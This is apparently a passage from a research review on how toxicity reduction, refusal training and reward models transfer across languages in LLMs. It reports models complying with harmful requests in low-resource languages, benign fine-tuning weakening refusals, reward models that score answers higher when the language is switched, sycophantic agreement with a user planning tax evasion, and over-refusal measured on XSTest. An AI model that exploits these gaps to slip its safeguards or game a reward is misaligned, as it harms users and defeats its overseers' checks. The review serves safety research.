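DPO reduced toxicity by 37–41% in three models and by 11% in Gemma, while SFT increased it in all four. The likely reason is that SFT only raises the probability of inoffensive text, whereas DPO also lowers the probability of the toxic answer in each pair. The control supports this explanation, because SFT on DetoxDPO's preferred answers used the same inoffensive text and still failed to reduce toxicity. The comparison is imperfect because the learning rate for SFT was 30 times higher.

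It is less clear why SFT made things worse. It may have undone some earlier safety training. Gemma's score after SFT on the preferred answers, 0.571, is close to the 0.597 of its pretrained version. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 was slightly less toxic than the instruction-tuned one.

DPO seems to have worked partly by changing the genre of the text. Two readers of the outputs noticed that DPO-trained models often continued a toxic prompt as if it were a quotation in a news story. After an Italian prompt containing a threat to kill Jews, the DPO-trained Gemma model continued with an Italian headline about anti-Semitic threats. The Gemma version trained on Jigsaw comments repeated the threat in English.

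Supervised fine-tuning can reduce toxicity, but its effect varies so much with the training language and the type of prompt that it would be risky to rely on. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 300 inoffensive sentences in a single language, then tested them in seven. Before training, Aya Expanse's average toxicity on new toxic prompts was 23.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. Training on Spanish lowered it by 10.6 points and German by 9.7, but English raised it by 2.9, Hindi by 7.9 and Chinese by 10.1. On harmless prompts, training in any of the languages raised average toxicity, and English doubled it from 10.5 to 21.0.

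Researchers will be unable to rerun any of these measurements after December 31, 2026, which Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day.

### Pretraining share as a predictor

Detoxification by DPO transferred well to French, Portuguese, German and Swedish. It transferred poorly to Dutch, even though Dutch is closely related to English and was among the languages that improved most in Li and colleagues' study of mGPT. Language family therefore doesn't reliably predict how well detoxification transfers.

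Neplenbroek and colleagues looked for a better one. They computed rank correlations between the change in each language's toxicity and several of its properties, including its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers rarely publish their exact training mix, so this share stands in for the amount of each language in pretraining. The team also tested the average cosine similarity between the model's vectors for sentences in that language and in English. Negative numbers mean that languages with more data, or greater similarity, lost more toxicity:

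| Model | Share of Common Crawl | Similarity to English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, pretrained | −0.60 | −0.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | −0.30 | −0.22 |
| Llama 3.1, pretrained | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Aya 23 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.04 | 0.47 |

Pretraining share is a more consistent predictor than similarity, although similarity did slightly better in the pretrained Gemma model. Neither worked well for the Aya models, perhaps because Cohere deliberately trained them on 23 languages, so the mix of languages on the web poorly reflects their training data. The researchers report that the correlations with pretraining share are statistically significant for the Gemma and Llama models, but with 16 languages a value like −0.30 is weak evidence.

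The result also doesn't refute the explanation that detoxification transfers between languages through similar vectors. Average cosine similarity is a different measure from the retrieval accuracy Li and colleagues used, and scarce training text may itself make a language's vectors less like the English ones.

### Harmless, but no longer German

In one example from the study, Llama 3.1 continues a German prompt with toxic German text. After English detoxification, the continuation is harmless but no longer in German, so it still fails the user. The toxicity score doesn't reflect this failure because it measures only how offensive a text is. If the original scored 0.8 and the new text scored 0.1, the improvement of 0.7 would be the same as for polite German text that scored 0.1.

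To deal with this, the researchers discarded continuations that Perspective API did not identify as in the prompt's language. The averages barely changed. For Llama 3.1 after DPO, EMT was 0.367 before this filtering and 0.341 after it.

This filter can make a model look less toxic than it is. A prompt's score depends only on its most toxic continuation, so discarding continuations can lower the score but never raise it. If each German continuation has a 5% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is 72% among 25 but 23% among 5. A model that switched to English in 20 of 25 continuations would therefore seem much safer in German, even if the way it writes German had not changed.

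The separate language consistency measure is better evidence. It didn't fall for the Aya models after DPO, so switching languages doesn't explain their lower toxicity. Llama 3.1 became less consistent, so some of its improvement could come from writing less in the language of the prompt.

With the Aya models, DPO instead reduced fluency, measured by how predictable the text was to another language model, mT5-XL. Surprisingly, it also made the text more varied, as measured by the share of different words that were not already in the prompt. Llama 3.1 lost very little accuracy on exam questions. SFT did more damage. On all the larger datasets, it reduced question-answering accuracy, variety and language consistency, although the toxicity datasets made the text that was still in the right language more fluent. Language consistency did not fall in the same way in English. The researchers recommend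 training against bias and toxicity in the language concerned, especially if the model has seen little text in that language.

### English as the fallback

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) found the same problem with different data. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed, and trained it with DPO on 2,889 English prompts, with a refusal as the preferred answer. The resulting model answered Spanish prompts in Spanish 99.9% of the time, but German prompts in German only 44.6% of the time and Slovak prompts in Slovak only 23.4%. On RTP-LX, it gave harmful responses 0.99% of the time on average, compared with 2.23% for a version trained equally on 12 languages, so a developer who looked only at harm would choose English-only training.

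English data may not be the main reason the model answers in the wrong language. The stripped model already answered in Slovak only about 74% of the time, and after training on German alone, only 17.0% of answers to German prompts were in German. A 70-billion-parameter model from the same family almost always answered in the prompt's language after training on each of the four main mixtures, so the problem may depend heavily on model size.

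Other models fall back on English even without detoxification. Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-20b, the safest of the open models they compared, and it almost always refused with the same English sentence. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) studied models that answer from retrieved documents and found that most answers in the wrong language were in English, even when neither the question nor the documents were. *BabelArena* (2026) reports that English accounted for 91.2% of the labelled language switches by AI agents, often in short remarks such as "Let me check the weather now". *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that several small reasoning models failed more often to answer in the requested language as tasks got harder.

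*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) found that, at points where Qwen3-8B was liable to slip into another language, the most probable token was in the wrong language 56.74% of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time. Software can therefore block the wrong-language tokens while the model writes, without retraining it. *TLPO* (2026) instead proposes training the model only at the points where it is liable to slip.

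In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) retrained only the last few layers, which determine the output language and hold 3–5% of the parameters. This brought language consistency above 98% in six languages for Qwen3-32B and BLOOM, about as high as retraining the whole model, without reducing accuracy. Their tests covered exam questions, arithmetic and reading comprehension, so it remains unclear whether a detoxified model would stay detoxified once it went back to answering in German.

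## What adding more training languages changes

The simplest way to stop a model from switching to English is to include other languages in its fine-tuning data. Two or three are often enough, but their effect on answer quality depends on the task, the model's size and how much of each language was in the pretraining data.

### Two or three languages for a chatbot

Early studies tested how little non-English data developers need. Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, first tuned a Llama 2 model on 15,000 instructions, all in English. People rated its answers for helpfulness from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.77 in English and 1.35 across French, Portuguese and Russian. Most of the non-English answers were in the right language, but they contained more factual errors than the English ones. For example, the model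 explained the rules of games popular in the United States well in English but often made them up in the other languages. Adding machine-translated instructions made the model answer in the right language more often but did not make it more accurate.

The transfer was also fragile. With a different set of only 1,000 English examples, helpfulness fell slightly in English, to 1.60, but dropped to 0.94 in the other languages. Too high a learning rate made the model switch to English.

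In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 on a fixed total of 3,200 examples, replacing 200 English examples for each language they added. In languages with a fair amount of pretraining data, helpfulness rose sharply with the first added language and levelled off at three languages, counting English. Languages left out of the fine-tuning did about as well as those included. Part of the rise probably came from answering in the right language, because the team gave the lowest score to any answer in the wrong one. In Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which had very little pretraining data, the answers looked convincing at first but were mostly nonsense, even after multilingual tuning.

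Larger models seem to need fewer examples in languages other than English. Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, started with 10,000 English examples for each task and added up to 5,000 in each of Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. For a model with 7 billion parameters, instruction following and summarisation stopped improving after about 400 examples per language, while mathematics needed roughly 13 times as many. A model with 35 billion parameters did nearly as well when trained on English examples alone as when trained on the mixtures. Languages outside the mixture improved too, but when the researchers trained on one task at a time, the gap between these languages and the included ones stayed about as large as after English-only training.

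### The 220-run study

In that experiment, adding languages also added new examples, so it is hard to tell which of the two helped. *English is Not All You Need* separates them better because it uses translations of the same examples in every language. For each of two tasks, the researchers trained five models on each of 22 mixtures of one to ten languages, for a total of 220 supervised fine-tuning runs. Three of the models were from the Qwen 3 family and two were from Gemma 3, with sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

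One task was school mathematics, with 10,000 worked solutions per language. In the other, the model read a user's request and wrote a call to a software function, such as a calculator. A call counted as correct only if the function name and every argument were exactly right. The team tested the models in English, Spanish, Japanese, Bengali and Swahili, and also in Telugu, which none of the mixtures included.

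The table compares training on English plus one other language with training on English alone. It gives the median change in accuracy, in percentage points, and how often the bilingual model did better:

| Language of the test | Software calls | Mathematics | Bilingual model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | +9.3 | +8.4 | 87.5% |
| Other non-English languages | +3.4 | +1.6 | 74.4% |
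| English | +0.9 | +3.4 | 75.0% |

Adding Swahili examples improved results in Swahili and, less predictably, in English, even though the English data was the same in both cases. However, the bilingual models had twice as many examples, and training on two versions of each problem might help regardless of the language. Every run continued long enough to converge, so more passes over the English data would probably not have closed the gap. The team leaves a comparison with equal amounts of training text to future work.

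As the team added more languages beyond the first two, performance generally kept improving in low-resource languages and levelled off in high-resource ones without getting worse. The exception was the smallest model, whose software calls became slightly less accurate when it was trained on more than four or five languages.

To test whether training on a variety of languages can make up for leaving one out, the researchers compared models trained on English plus the test language with models trained on four, six or nine languages that did not include it. In the two largest models, training on six or nine other languages matched or beat direct training in Spanish and Japanese. In Bengali and Swahili, even training on nine other languages matched direct training in only 62.5% of cases. That percentage comes from only two models, two tasks and two languages, but its direction is consistent with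 the other results.

In a regression over all the runs, including the test language in the training mixture is associated with roughly 9 percentage points more accuracy, while going from one training language to ten is associated with roughly 3.6 points more. Adding some Swahili data is therefore likely to improve accuracy in Swahili more than adding many other languages would.

### Reinforcement learning in eleven languages

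Reinforcement learning might depend less on the language of the examples than supervised fine-tuning, because it rewards the result rather than particular words. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning generalised better across languages than supervised fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, and that training on non-English data worked better than training on English.

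In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them, for example by checking the final number. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. GRPO does this without the second network that some older methods use to estimate the expected score.

*GRPO Beyond English* applies this method to nine models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each model had one run in each of eleven languages, plus a multilingual run that drew each question's language at random from the eleven. All runs lasted 500 steps, so the multilingual run had no more questions than the others, and only about one eleventh of them were in any given language. The questions were computer-generated puzzles in subjects such as arithmetic, logic and geometry.

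These are the average improvements, in percentage points, on new puzzles of the kinds used in training:

| Test language | Trained on that language | English only | All eleven | Best other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 25.6 | 21.8 | 23.2 | 24.6 (Spanish) |
| Chinese | 27.5 | 20.5 | 23.1 | 22.6 (Russian) |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 18.9 | 22.6 | 23.1 (Bengali) |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 20.5 (Telugu) |

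English was not the best outside source for any of these languages, and for Swahili it was one of the weakest. Language family explains some of the pattern, such as Spanish helping French, but not all of it. In two of the Qwen models, the best outside source for Chinese was Bengali.

Since a developer can't easily know the best source language in advance, multilingual training is a sensible compromise. It averaged 0.3 points below the best source for each language in the pretrained Qwen models, and 1.3 points below in the Qwen models with earlier fine-tuning. It still did worse than training only on the test language.

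Besides sharing puzzles, the runs in the table gave models a bonus for reasoning in English, which probably made transfer easier. The models reasoned in English about 90% of the time, so a model trained on Telugu questions mostly practised English reasoning. But transfer did not depend entirely on English reasoning. When the researchers rewarded the smallest pretrained Qwen model for reasoning in Telugu instead, training on Telugu questions still raised its scores by an average of 27.9 points across 14 languages, compared with 34.6 points with the English bonus.

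Training in one language can also make a model worse in others. When the team trained the already fine-tuned Qwen models on Swahili or Telugu, the models became much worse at puzzles containing English text, but not at puzzles in the training language. On hard mathematics, Qwen3-4B lost an average of 15.7 points in the training language and 20.7 in the others, while its scores on easy mathematics hardly changed. Training on English questions mostly avoided these losses, and multilingual training was less reliable. Scores on puzzles like those in the training set improved everywhere, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the losses.

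### Reward models that score other languages

A program can check a number in any language, but judging a summary or a conversation usually takes a reward model, and the human comparisons used to train one are expensive to collect in every language. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tried reusing a reward model from a different language. A reward model built on a multilingual model can score Spanish answers even if it was trained only on English comparisons. The language model can then write several Spanish answers and return the highest-scoring one, or reinforcement learning can make high-scoring answers more probable.

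The researchers tested this on summaries in six languages and conversations in three. In the best cases, human judges preferred the new answers to those of the supervised model more than 70% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. Reusing the original reward model also worked slightly better than translating the comparisons and training a new reward model for each language. Averaged over 30 language pairs, with a large language model as the judge, the win rates were 58.8% and 57.5%. English was usually a good source language, unlike in the GRPO study.

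Sometimes a reward model from another language even worked better than one trained on human ratings in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a Spanish reward model may score particular Spanish words too highly, which a model writing Spanish can learn to exploit. That model has less opportunity to exploit an English reward model's bias toward particular English words. Their evidence is thin, because word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model judged its own language and 63% when it judged another.

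Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, found a more consistent advantage for English. They trained reward models on 86,000 English comparisons or on machine translations of them, then tested how often each model picked the better of two answers. In Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, the English-trained models had higher average accuracy than those trained on translations, by 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points. In Chinese, they were up to 26.7 points better on reasoning but 11 to 14 points worse on ordinary conversation. Because the other models learned from machine translations, the experiment can't show how well a model trained on Korean speakers' own judgements would have done.

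Training on translated preference data can make a model worse in low-resource languages. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, trained Llama 3 with DPO on English preference pairs and their translations into one other language. An automatic judge preferred the result to the supervised version 65% of the time in Korean, but only 46% in Swahili and 35% in Bengali. Their own method ranks four answers to each prompt, from best to worst: the good answer in the prompt's language, the good English answer, the bad answer in the prompt's language, and the bad English answer. This raised the figures to 62% in Swahili and 54% in Bengali.

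Reward models have improved. *M-RewardBench* (2024), a test in 23 languages, found a significant gap in accuracy between English and the other languages. *mR3* (2025) narrowed the gap by training on many languages, and *CroCo* (2026) reports that newer models outperform those originally tested in *M-RewardBench*.

But this kind of test only checks whether a model correctly ranks two answers in the same language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck et al., 2026) gave eight automatic judges the same answers in 23 languages and found that languages with less training text tended to get higher scores. On safety questions, one reward model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. Yet with the same pass mark for both languages, 23% of answers passed in English and 67% in Ukrainian. One bad answer, which accepted the premise that free speech leads to hate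 speech, scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored 3.57 and passed. In reinforcement learning, a model might earn a higher reward just by changing language.

### Right answers and preferences

The 220-run study and the GRPO study both used tasks with one right answer. A sum has the same answer in Swahili as in English, so a method learned in one language is useful in all of them, and more transfer is better. But preferences can differ between communities. If English-speaking annotators preferred blunt advice and Japanese-speaking annotators preferred tactful advice, a reward model trained on the English comparisons would favour blunt answers in Japanese too. The better its training transferred, the further it would push Japanese answers from what Japanese speakers want. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a good answer remains good in translation,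 and expect it to work less well on culture-specific tasks.

Adding more languages does not remove this problem if the new data is translated from English. Neither Hong and colleagues' Korean data nor Lee and colleagues' Bengali data contained judgements by speakers of the language. Such data can teach a model to write in Korean or Bengali while passing on whatever preferences the English data contained.

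*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on ten cultures by having them pick the most suitable of four answers. The models did consistently well on safety. They did worst on values, where their accuracy varied a lot between cultures. The values questions came from the World Values Survey, an international survey of public opinion.

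The researchers then used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model with GRPO. A reward model's accuracy on *M-RewardBench*, which consists of translated English material, explained less than 10% of the variation in how well the trained models handled cultural questions. Accuracy on the new cultural test explained more than 60%. The weaker reward models' scores also tended to change more when the team rephrased an answer or switched its language than when the team altered its cultural content.

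## Why refusals carry over poorly to some languages

Refusals carry over to other languages very unevenly, although developers want them to carry over as fully as arithmetic does. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested the released version of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. The model gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the English requests and 34.6% of the Latvian ones. The gap was much smaller in the version with 70 billion parameters, at 3.3% in English and 5.6% in Latvian.

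### Recognising harm, then refusing

English detoxification makes offensive words less likely, and some of the neurons that promote such words do so in several languages. A model can therefore write less toxic text without understanding what the user wants. To refuse, however, the model has to recognise that a request is harmful, and a polite question about forging a prescription may contain no offensive words. That recognition then has to trigger the refusal the model learned from English examples. If either step fails in Hausa, the model will probably answer the question. This would explain why refusals transfer less evenly than detoxification, but the comparison is an inference because researchers have mostly studied the two with different models and prompts.

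Sometimes a model lacks the local knowledge needed to recognise a harm. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, one of which found that gpt-oss-20b recommended toxic local products to Hausa speakers as safe. In Krasnodębska and colleagues' European tests, the same model gave unsafe answers at most 2% of the time. More refusal training would not help a model that lacks the information that a product is poisonous. According to the review, most studies attribute weak transfer to uneven pretraining, which leaves much of a model's safety knowledge tied to high-resource languages.

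### What a refusal direction measures

To find out which step fails, researchers compare a model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages is called a refusal direction:

$$r_L=\bar h_L(\text{harmful})-\bar h_L(\text{harmless}),\qquad \text{share kept}=\frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_L}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

Here *h̄_L* is the average vector at the last token of prompts in language *L*, taken at one layer, and *r*_en is the English direction. The share kept is 100% if harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in the same way and by the same amount as in English. It is zero if the difference in *L* is at right angles to the English one, and negative if the two point in roughly opposite directions. The name is slightly misleading because the calculation uses only the prompts, not the model's answers. The result reflects anything that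 distinguishes the two sets of prompts, including their topics.

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They machine-translated English questions that a model should decline to answer. Native speakers corrected the translations and wrote a second version of each question that fitted local culture and ways of speaking.

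With the literal translations, Mistral, Llama and Qwen 2.5 kept less than 10% of the English signal at layer 16 in 11 of the 12 model-language pairs, and the share was negative in six of those. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. The Swahili difference had a cosine similarity of 0.46 to the English one and was about 59% as long, which multiply to 27%. The localised questions produced similar figures.

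The models represented the literal and localised versions very similarly, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.996. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models represent the concepts but do not connect them to refusal. The similarity is weak evidence for this, because the researchers measured both versions relative to the same average for harmless questions. Two sets of questions about the same crimes would both lie far from harmless questions, in much the same direction, even if the model represented only their topic.

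Mistral answered one harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so a poor command of the language can't fully explain its failure to refuse. A classifier trained to separate safe from unsafe English prompts also gave fairly high unsafe ratings to harmful Swahili prompts in Mistral, even though the share kept for Swahili was negative. The model may have recognised the prompts as harmful without linking them to the English refusal direction.

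The measure does not predict refusals very well. Oppong and colleagues calculated how likely the models were to begin with a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or its local equivalent. For literal translations, this averaged 3.6% in Hausa and about 0.2% in each of the other three languages. Yet Hausa kept less than 1% of the English signal in all three models. The calculation misses refusals in unexpected words or languages. The models also often wrote repetitive or corrupted text, especially in Amharic, so some of the failures may have little to do with safety. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The comparison with the English direction is only a correlation.

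### Is the refusal direction universal?

These results seem to contradict *Refusal Direction Is Universal across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025). That paper reported that refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages, and that a direction taken from one language where a model reliably refuses also controlled its refusals in others. The claim covered 14 languages, but *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) points out that only Yoruba was clearly low-resource, and that it was an exception even in the 2025 results.

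Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B and machine-translated prompts. The table gives the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse, and a silhouette score for how well its internal vectors separated harmful from harmless prompts. The score is near 1 when the two kinds of prompt form distinct clusters and near 0 when they overlap.

| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Separation |
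|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Only the Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to the English one. The English and Belarusian directions were also closely tied to refusals in most of the languages tested, while the Bashkir and Tajik directions had no reliable connection with refusals in any language. The claim of universality therefore holds up fairly well for languages in which the model already refuses, which are the only ones the 2025 paper's title covers, but it gives little reassurance to Tajik speakers.

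The low separation scores suggest that recognition is part of the problem, whereas Oppong and colleagues attribute most of it to the second step. Both steps could fail, to different degrees in different languages. A more direct test would be to ask a model in Tajik whether each request is harmful, then check whether it refuses the ones it correctly identified as harmful.

The result also depends on the layer at which researchers measure. At layer 30, where Ivanova calculated the main results, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one. The Bashkir direction matched the English one better at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction matched it better at around layers 20 to 25. A low score at one layer, including layer 16 in Oppong and colleagues' study, therefore doesn't prove that the signal is absent elsewhere in the model. Ivanova's refusal figures also need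 careful interpretation, because Ivanova counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, and a confused reply in Bashkir may be of no use to a criminal.

### Training refusals in English alone

Krasnodębska and colleagues' DPO experiments on Llama models stripped of their refusals also show how far refusals learned in English spread. These are the average percentages of unsafe answers in Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian after training on different mixtures of languages:

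| Training data | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| English only | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages, including English | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| All languages except English | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 6.0 | 0.8 |

English-only training produced most of the reduction in unsafe answers in both models, so refusals can transfer between languages. But it left serious gaps in the larger model, the 70B, which still gave unsafe answers to 19.8% of Slovenian requests and 13.5% of Slovak ones. After training on all 12 languages, those rates were 1.5% and 0.7%. A developer who tested the English-only version just in English would have missed these gaps, because its unsafe answer rate there was 0.05%.

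The English-only run also had one twelfth as much data as the full mixture, so the amount of data could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Training on six high-resource languages used six times as many examples as English alone, yet 5.2% of the model's answers in the other six languages were unsafe. Adding examples in those other languages lowered the figure to 0.8%.

The 8B results do not support the paper's conclusion that English-only training is insufficient, because that training produced fewer unsafe answers than the full mixture. This is possibly because the 8B model often replied in English after English-only training, and it may refuse more readily in English. The researchers observe that forcing Llama 8B to stay in the user's language can make it less safe. The 70B model almost always answered in the language of the prompt, so it had to refuse in Slovenian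 to count as safe. The released 70B model was safer than the released 8B model in the weaker languages, but English-only training was no better a substitute for multilingual training at the larger size.

Both models had also gone through Meta's safety training before their refusals were removed. The English examples may therefore have partly restored refusal behavior the models had already learned. If so, refusals would spread less in a model that had never learned them than they did in this experiment.

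The team also trained the 8B model on each language separately and found that refusals transferred better between related languages. After training on Slovak, the model gave unsafe answers to 4.6% of Czech requests but 17.6% of English ones. After training on Spanish, the figures were 1.9% in Portuguese and 18.0% in Lithuanian. However, a well-resourced language seems to be a better source of refusals than a closely related one with little text. After training on French, the model gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of Slovak requests, compared with 6.1% after training on Czech. Lithuanian and Latvian are close relatives, but each was a poor source for the other.

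### How harmless training weakens refusals

Further training can undo some of what a model has learned about refusing, even if the new examples have nothing to do with safety. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 ordinary English instructions and answers and checked that none were harmful. They translated the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog, and trained LoRA adapters for six small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, each on a single language. The study covered 357 models, including repeated runs and the original models.

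The researchers tested each model on 440 harmful requests in English and on versions of those requests in the language it was trained on. The largest change they highlight was in Gemma 3 4B, which complied with four times as many Portuguese requests after training on Portuguese. Training the same model on English hardly changed its compliance in English, so testing an English-trained version in English would not have revealed the problem.

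Training in one language also changed refusals in another. Before this training, Llama 3.2 1B complied with 34.5% of the English requests. It complied with 38.4% after training on harmless data in English, and 50.5% after training on harmless data in Hindi. The Hindi training also lowered compliance with the Hindi requests from 23.0% to 13.7%. Someone adapting this model for Hindi speakers would therefore have made it less safe for English speakers, but a test only in Hindi would have shown an improvement.

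Ordinary training examples contain answers and few refusals, so they may push the model towards answering in general. The inner-product argument allows this push to spread to harmful requests and other languages, but it does not predict the size or direction of the effect in each model. The smallest Qwen model complied with fewer harmful requests after training in nearly every language. It also answered fewer harmless requests, so the training had probably damaged it. Changes in general ability did not consistently explain the results in the other models.

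Larger internal changes also did not lead to larger changes in behaviour. Hawkins and colleagues measured how far training moved the models' internal representation of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Training on English moved it furthest in five of the six models, yet the English-trained models often stayed closest to their original rate of compliance.

Some of these effects depend on how strong the training is. With a gentler setting, Gemma 3 1B's compliance with English requests rose from 30.2% to 36.8% after Portuguese training, compared with 72.0% under the main setting. In smaller tests with the gentler setting, Llama 3.1 8B also became more compliant in English, while Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters became less compliant. The Irish results are the least reliable because reviewers judged 17% of the sampled Irish training examples to be inaccurate translations.

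### Agreeing with the user

A model can also fail by endorsing what a user proposes. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared sycophancy across 38 languages and six models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. In one of their prompts, a user plans to evade taxes through an offshore shell company and asks the model to agree that taxation is theft.

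The researchers gave each model two prewritten replies, one that agreed and one that declined to agree, and calculated the average log-probability per token of each. They counted a case as sycophantic if the agreeing reply scored higher. In 19 high-resource languages, this happened in 21% to 37% of cases, depending on the model. In Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Assamese and Odia, which are almost absent from ordinary instruction tuning, it happened in 35% to 57%. The gap between the two groups of languages was about as large for neutral subjects such as diet as for dangerous ones such as illegal activity. In Qwen 2.5, for example, it was 18.2 percentage points for neutral subjects and 19.8 for dangerous ones.

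A model that could not understand the language at all would choose each reply about half the time. In the five weakest languages, three of the six models chose the agreeing reply at an average rate between their high-resource rate and 50%, and the other three averaged 55% to 57%. These rates and the similar gap on neutral subjects look more like a loss of understanding than a stronger tendency to please the user, though Shah and colleagues describe the result as a collapse of alignment. Some models chose agreement more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which guessing alone would not produce. But the agreeing replies often repeat the user's own words, such as "smart people" in the tax reply, and a model that processes Khmer poorly may assign repeated words an especially high probability.

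Shah and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of refusals to tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens a model uses per word. A tokenizer designed mostly for English may keep an English word whole but split a Khmer word into many fragments. They argue that this fragmentation weakens the model's representation of meaning, so the learned tendency to decline never takes effect. Fertility was strongly correlated with sycophancy in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen. In Sarvam-M, whose tokenizer and training data favour Indian languages, sycophancy was slightly lower in the 14 low-resource languages (19.5%) than in the high-resource ones (20.5%), but it rose to 56.8% in the weakest five languages.

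The paper goes too far in calling the Sarvam-M result causal evidence, because Sarvam-M had both more suitable training data and a more suitable tokenizer, and either could have produced the improvement. Languages with high fertility usually also have little training text and often their own script. The study measures fertility by counting tokens between spaces, which exaggerates it for Khmer, Lao and Burmese, three of the five weakest languages, because they do not normally put spaces between words.

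A regression in the same paper fits the data much better when it includes language family and script, but this is almost inevitable because the 38 languages belong to ten families and use 18 scripts, many of which occur only once. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, researchers would have to train two models on the same text with different tokenizers. Until someone does, fertility is a reasonable warning sign and a plausible contributing cause.

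### Repairing the shared pathways

If a model refuses reliably in English but less so in other languages, a developer might try to strengthen the parts that handle refusals in both. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu et al., 2026) looked for neurons that matter when a model refuses harmful requests but not when it answers ordinary ones. The researchers linked neurons in neighbouring layers that tend to be active together or influence one another into networks they called safety pathways. The English pathways overlapped with those for other languages. The researchers then trained only the parameters in the English pathways, between 0.46% and 0.71% of each model, on English refusals and their translations.

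Their analysis shows why the translations matter. Let *g*_en and *g_L* be the gradients of the refusal loss in English and in language *L*, restricted to the shared parameters. A small training step of size η changes the loss in language *L* by approximately:

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_L\approx-\eta\,\big(g_L\cdot g_{\text{en}}+\alpha\,g_L\cdot g_L\big)$$

The weight on examples in language *L* is α, which is zero if all the data is English. The loss in *L* then falls only if the English gradient and the gradient for *L* have a positive cosine. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is 0.2. With learning rate η, English data alone lowers the loss in *L* by 0.2η, while adding equally weighted examples in *L* lowers it by 1.2η. The examples in *L* help even when the gradients are at right angles.

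The results fit this analysis. Llama 3.1 8B originally gave harmful answers to 24.4% of the requests in one test set, averaged over five languages including English, and the repair reduced this to 1.0%. In Swahili the figure fell from 48.6% to 1.3%. In the same kind of test, Gemma 2 9B's rate fell from 3.8% to 1.2% with English data alone and to 0.2% with the translations. The repair also helped languages missing from the training data. When the team left out each of five languages in turn, Gemma's average rate of harmful answers in the missing language fell from 3.7% to 0.7%.

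Training the chosen parameters worked better than training an equally small random selection. But an ordinary LoRA adapter, with about twice as many trainable parameters, did almost as well as the repair in Gemma and Llama, so most of the improvement in those two models may come from the refusal data. The repair's clearer advantage is that it left scores on mathematics and general knowledge almost unchanged.

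A model could also score well on all these tests by refusing too much. To check for this, Miao and colleagues used XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. After the repair, refusals of these questions fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3-8B. Refusals of multilingual exam questions stayed below 0.6% in all three models, though few exam questions look dangerous. XSTest was written in English, but the repair changed refusals most in languages such as Bengali and Swahili. A developer would need a similar test in those languages to check whether the models now refuse harmless questions there too.

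## Political opinions trained in English appear in four other languages

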